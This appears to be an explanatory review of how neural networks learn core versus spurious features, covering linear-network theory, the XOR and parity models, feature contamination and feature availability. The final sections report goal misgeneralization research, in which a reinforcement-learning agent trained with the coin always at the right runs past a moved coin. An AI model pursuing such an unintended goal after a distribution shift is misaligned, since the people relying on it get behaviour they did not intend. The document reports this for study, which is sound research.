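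The theorem requires Γ to be positive and does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. For ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, along the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as any other. Deeper layers are therefore closer to having a single mode, as in a linear network, although the guaranteed ratio is only 2 at layer 16. Bantzis et al. suggest that training then continues from saddle to saddle, but this remains unproved.

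### The case for solving linear models first

Simon and colleagues argue that sciences of complex systems usually begin with simple, solvable cases, and that deep linear networks retain many typical behaviours of deep learning, including saddles, sudden transitions and a strong dependence on the starting weights. They add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to include the linear case. A 2025 position paper by Nam and colleagues likewise urges researchers to solve layerwise linear models first. These models are linear in each layer's weights when the other layers stay fixed, and they include gated linear networks as well as deep linear ones.

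The alternative is to start with models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights. Simon and colleagues say that each existing model of this kind captures only part of nonlinear learning, and that no common framework has emerged. For linear networks, by contrast, one set of equations covers many datasets, because the equations depend on the data only through Σ and C.

The method worked well for the saddle-escape law. Rawal and DeWeese first solved a chain of single linear units, which gave them the form of the law. They then identified the steps of the calculation that nonlinearity would disturb and proved limits on the disturbance, which established where the law applies.

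A similar-looking loss curve is much weaker evidence. The tanh networks that Saxe simulated in 2013 roughly followed the linear learning curves, and tanh units line up along one direction early in training. But Zhang and colleagues point out that tanh units with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so such networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. A smooth exponential fall in the loss can also mislead. It often indicates lazy training, but a linear network that starts with large weights of exactly the right rank shows the same fall and still ends at the low-rank solution typical of rich training.

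The weights can provide better evidence than the loss curve of why a network learns in stages. In the version of their work published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues show that stages caused by the data leave low-rank weights, in which many units share a few directions, while stages caused by the starting weights leave sparse weights, in which a few units have large weights and the rest stay near zero. An experimenter who sees a network learn a spurious feature before a core feature could use this difference to check whether the linear explanation applies.

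## Where nonlinear networks behave differently

Linear theory is most misleading when the core feature is more complex than the spurious one. A linear network cannot represent such a core feature, so linear theory cannot predict when a nonlinear network will learn it. ReLU networks also learn features that are uncorrelated with the label, which linear networks do not. In addition, ReLU networks rely on easily extracted features more than the best fit to the data requires.

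### A core feature that linear networks miss

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse data with d inputs that each equal 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two:

y = −x₁x₂

The core feature is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they match. The third input is the spurious feature, which equals the label y in most training examples and −y in the remaining fraction q. The other d − 3 inputs are noise. The labels contain no errors, so the core feature determines them completely.

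The inputs in these data are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the exact solutions for whitened inputs describe how a linear network learns from them. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own, because each is 1 and −1 equally often in both classes. The only nonzero entry of C belongs to x₃ and equals 1 − 2q. The single mode therefore points along the spurious input, and the training optimum is (1 − 2q)x₃. However long the network trains, it classifies every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly.

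A ReLU network can do better, since four hidden units reproduce the label exactly:

y = ½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)]

The data also break both symmetry conditions under which ReLU networks train like linear ones. The inputs x and −x are not equally common, and they have the same label. According to the second explanation, a network that can represent the exclusive-or should ignore x₃, because the best fit doesn't need it. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if the minority is small enough, the network instead relies on x₃ for a long time.

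### How the spurious feature gets ahead

The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with small random starting weights. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step. Training has three phases.

The first phase is very short. Each hidden unit has an output weight a and a weight w₃ on the spurious input x₃. If a and w₃ have the same sign, the unit pushes the prediction towards x₃, and training strengthens both weights. If the signs differ, w₃ shrinks, passes through zero and then grows with the same sign as a. The phase ends when the signs agree in every unit.

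In the second phase, the spurious weights grow exponentially. The core weights, those on x₁ and x₂, can grow exponentially too, but the initial push on them is weaker by a factor of about √d, apart from logarithmic terms, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that factor is 100. The push is weaker because a unit learns the exclusive-or only from examples in which x₁ and x₂ determine whether the unit is on; the contributions of other examples cancel. When there are many noise inputs, they usually determine whether the unit is on. By the end of this phase, the network predicts x₃ on almost every example.

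The third phase takes up most of training. Let γ be half the average squared spurious weight over all hidden units. The margin is about γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, and the spurious weights grow at a rate proportional to

1 − q − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

This rate falls as γ rises, because the network already classifies the majority examples confidently, so they contribute little gradient. The core weights slow down for the same reason. They also lose gradient because the large spurious weights now determine whether each unit is on, so x₁ and x₂ have almost no influence on it. The minority examples still have large errors, but there are too few of them to change the outcome.

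Glasgow proved that about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, are enough to learn the exclusive-or when the data contain no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar later proved that after about that many steps on the data with a spurious feature, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows.

The proof requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d. This condition only compares rates, so it gives no cutoff for any particular number of inputs. The theorem also describes the network at only one time in training, so it does not establish whether the network would learn the exclusive-or later.

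### A minority of constant size

If q stays fixed, the spurious weights stop growing when γ reaches ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.94 for a minority of 5%. Above that value they shrink, so the core feature can grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units. When the minority was large enough, several units switched to the exclusive-or around step 500 while others kept the spurious feature. Wider networks with a large enough minority classified both groups perfectly by the end of training.

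They have no proof for this case, but they solved an idealised version with a single hidden unit, in which γ is the square of the spurious weight. If the spurious weight is at its equilibrium and the core weight starts at a small value w₀, the core weight catches up after

time = ln(√γ/w₀) / (2q(1 − q)γ)

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses w₀ = 0.001.

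| Minority share | γ at equilibrium | Growth rate of core weight | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

The wait is finite for any fixed minority size, but it grows without limit as the minority shrinks. This is consistent with the theorem, where the core feature is still unlearned at the time the proof covers if the minority shrinks to zero. The formula ignores interactions between units, so it explains the simulations only roughly.

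### Complexity matters more than correlation

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the complexity of both the core and the spurious feature. Many of their features are parities, which are products of inputs that each equal 1 or −1. The exclusive-or is a parity of two inputs, apart from its sign. Parities of more inputs are harder to learn because knowing only some of the inputs gives no information about the product.

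They calculated the gradients at the start of training for n inputs, a core parity of c inputs and a spurious parity of s inputs. With q again as the minority share, the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient by a factor that scales as

(1 − 2q)n^((c − s)/2)

The √d advantage in the XOR model has the same form, with c = 2 and s = 1. Correlation affects the advantage only through 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, while the difference in complexity determines the power of n. With 100 inputs and c − s = 2, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in only 60% of examples would have an advantage of about 20, ignoring constants.

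This contradicts the first explanation as it is usually worded. Here the core feature has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the spurious feature has a correlation of only 1 − 2q. A late-fusion linear network given each feature's value as an input would learn the core feature first, but a ReLU network learns the spurious feature first because it has to construct the core feature from several inputs. A narrower claim still holds in the XOR model, where the correlation between the raw inputs and the label drives the earliest stage of learning.

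Linear theory does better at predicting how much learning one feature slows the learning of another. Suppose part of the network has already learned the best prediction from the spurious feature alone. Qiu and colleagues showed that the gradient on the core weights is then 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without the spurious correlation, where q is the fraction of minority examples. At the start, the network gives each class a probability of ½, so the error on every example is ½. Once it has learned the spurious feature, the error is q on majority examples and 1 − q on minority examples, which averages to 2q(1 − q). If 5% of examples are in the minority, the core gradient falls to 19% of its normal size.

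The late-fusion formula gives the same factor. If the core and spurious inputs are each 1 or −1 and squared loss replaces cross-entropy, the average product of the core input and the remaining error is 1 − (1 − 2q)² = 4q(1 − q).

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one delayed it substantially. Stronger correlation between the two features had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose steeply. Even when the features agreed in 99% of examples, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. With a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature led to worse performance.

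### What remains after the network learns the core feature

The networks usually kept the spurious feature even after they had learned the core one. Suppose the core part of the network contributes γ_c to every margin, while the spurious part contributes γ_s on majority examples and −γ_s on minority examples. For a 5% minority, minimising the cross-entropy gives a γ_s of 2.94 when γ_c is 0 and 1.75 when γ_c is 2. As γ_c grows further, γ_s approaches 1.47 rather than zero.

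The exact solution for a linear classifier with exponential loss has the same limit, ½ ln((1 − q)/q), so the loss function is enough to explain the persistence without any nonlinearity in the network. When the two features agreed in only about 60% of training examples, the networks gradually forgot the spurious one.

The arrangement of the hidden units differs more from the linear case. In a linear network with small starting weights, every hidden unit computes nearly the same mixture of core and spurious inputs. In the parity experiments, most units specialised in one feature or the other. Once a unit's spurious weights are much larger than its core weights, the spurious inputs alone determine when it is on. The gradients on its core weights then average to zero, so other units have to learn the core feature. In a small network, too few units might be left to learn it.

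LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in their simulations with a constant minority. This separation supports the third explanation, because last-layer retraining can reduce the weight on the spurious units without losing the core feature. In the theorem for a shrinking minority, by contrast, the core weights barely grow beyond their starting size, so there would be little of a learned core feature for retraining to recover.

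Qiu and colleagues also found tasks in which the two features develop together. A staircase function depends on the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

In a staircase function, the first term is easy to learn, and each term makes the next one easier. When the core and spurious features were staircases of 14 and 7 inputs, the network learned parts of both at the same time. Just Train Twice and a similar method then failed to find the minority examples reliably. Of all the examples that were either selected or truly in the minority, fewer than half were both, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Both methods found the minority well in the parity task, where the network learned the spurious feature much earlier than the core one.

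### Features with no relation to the label

All of these delays involve a feature that predicts the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a ReLU network can also fail after a distribution shift because of background features that are independent of the label in training and therefore not spurious.

Each input in the model is a sum of core and background features that point in perpendicular directions. The core features have the same sign as the label and determine it completely. The background features take values between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 after the shift. The network has two layers, and its output weights are fixed. Stochastic gradient descent trains the hidden layer with weight decay and the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1.

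Early in training, many hidden units become active for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Zhang and colleagues call this activation asymmetry. Up to a constant, the push on a unit's weight for a background feature with value z is

average of z × g in the unit's own class − average of z × g in the other class

where g is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. In a linear network g is always 1. The two averages are then equal, because z is independent of the label, and they cancel. In a ReLU network the second average is close to zero, so the background weight grows. Zhang and colleagues call the result feature contamination.

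A network with two hidden units shows why this does harm. Let the core features contribute y to one unit and −y to the other, and let the background contribute B to both. The output is

ReLU(y + B) − ReLU(−y + B)

For B between −1 and 1, this equals y(1 + B). The background scales the output equally for both classes, which changes the network's confidence. If B is 0.5 in training, the output is 1.5y. If it is −0.5 after the shift, the output falls to 0.5y, which still has the right sign but gives a hinge loss of 0.5. If B falls to −1 or below, both units switch off and the output is zero. Without the ReLU functions, the output would be (y + B) − (−y + B) = 2y, and the background would cancel.

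Zhang and colleagues proved that as the number of features grows, the training loss tends to zero but the loss after the shift does not, apart from logarithmic factors. This result concerns the loss, so it doesn't prove that the network misclassifies the shifted examples. In a linear network under the same conditions, the background weights stay near their small starting size.

None of the three explanations accounts for this failure. The background features have zero input-output correlation, and the best linear predictor gives them no weight. Refitting the last layer would not help in the two-unit example, because each class activates only one unit and B is part of that unit's output. Centring the inputs might help, because the push on a background weight depends on the average value of z. Once the unit is active for its whole class, the same formula implies that the push would be close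 to zero for a background feature with mean zero.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's features on images from a training distribution. These copies did about as well as CLIP on that distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, because any spurious correlations in CLIP's features should affect CLIP and its copies similarly. But a copy trained on fewer kinds of images could reproduce CLIP's features by relying on backgrounds that happen to accompany them in those images.

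A more specific test used CIFAR-10 images with added red pixels that were unrelated to the class. Visualisations of a ResNet's learned features showed clear changes in colour, which suggests that the network had learned the red background. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data leads the network to represent such features linearly rather than removing them, which makes them less harmful after a distribution shift.

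### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy for a network to extract from the input whether or not it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues call this ease availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label in training. Their shortcut features are more available than the core feature but no more predictive.

To vary availability, they placed a core and a shortcut feature along two random directions in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied the shortcut by a constant. This rescaling shouldn't affect the best linear fit, because the inputs vary in only two directions and 3,200 training examples are enough to determine both coefficients. Multiplying a feature by 64 divides its coefficient by 64.

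That would explain why the linear networks had little shortcut bias. Networks with ReLU or tanh units relied more on the shortcut even when the two features were equally predictive. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, ReLU networks could rely more on a less predictive shortcut if it was large enough. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large, the bias increased with network depth.

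Linear networks can also become sensitive to scale when they are trained with a ridge penalty or too little data. These effects should be small in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, so they are unlikely to explain the bias of the nonlinear networks.

Their theoretical explanation covers very wide networks in lazy training, with examples tightly clustered around the mean of each class. Under these assumptions, the kernel of a linear network has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Amplifying a feature can change the size of the output along this function, but not its shape. An approximate ReLU kernel has two such eigenfunctions, and amplifying a feature changes how the output combines them. If the features are equally predictive, the network then favours the more available one.

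This difference is extremely small near equal scaling, where it first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The calculation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias in an idealised case, but doesn't explain its size in the experiments. It also doesn't explain why the bias grows with depth, since it covers only two-layer networks.

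Tests on images showed the same preference. A ResNet-18 classified pictures that contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier.

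Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on these images, which suggests that the background had been too available. But the optimal classifier in this comparison uses the true predictiveness of each feature and identifies both features without error. If a network sometimes fails to recognise the bird, using the background can make its predictions more accurate, so the comparison may overstate the network's bias.

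### "Move right" or "go to the coin"

Sometimes two features fit the training data equally well, so neither predictivity nor the best fit determines which one the network will use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase a reward, and rewarded it for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

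When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the right end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities after a shift but acts as if it had a different goal. In linear theory's terms, the coin's position is the core feature and the right-hand direction is the spurious one.

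Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it continued to rely on the corner until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although either colour or shape would have identified the goal in training.

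Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reduces the coin experiment to a precise open problem. The game is one-dimensional, and a two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, instead of learning from rewards. The coin's position is random in a fraction ε of training episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is elsewhere. The answer should depend on ε, the number of hidden units and how the inputs encode the game.

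What a linear network learns depends on the input encoding, not on the starting weights. Suppose the network receives two numbers, the first always k and the second m when the coin is to the right and −m when it is to the left. If ε is zero, every training example is (k, m) with the answer "right", so the weights of a one-layer classifier grow along (k, m) from any starting point. When the coin is on the left, the output then has the sign of k² − m², so the network moves right if k is larger than m and goes to the coin if m is larger.

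With two ReLU units and no biases, the starting weights can matter even in this simple version. Suppose m is larger than k. If one unit is active in training and has a positive output weight, its input weights turn towards (k, m), so it eventually switches off when the coin is on the left. If the other unit is inactive in training, it receives no gradient and keeps its random weights. If that second unit is active when the coin is on the left, its random output weight alone determines which way the network moves.

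Levine reports that the standard infinite-width limits give the same answer as the linear case if training converges as their theorems assume. The general problem for finite-width networks was still open in September 2026, even with two hidden units and a coin that never moves in training.
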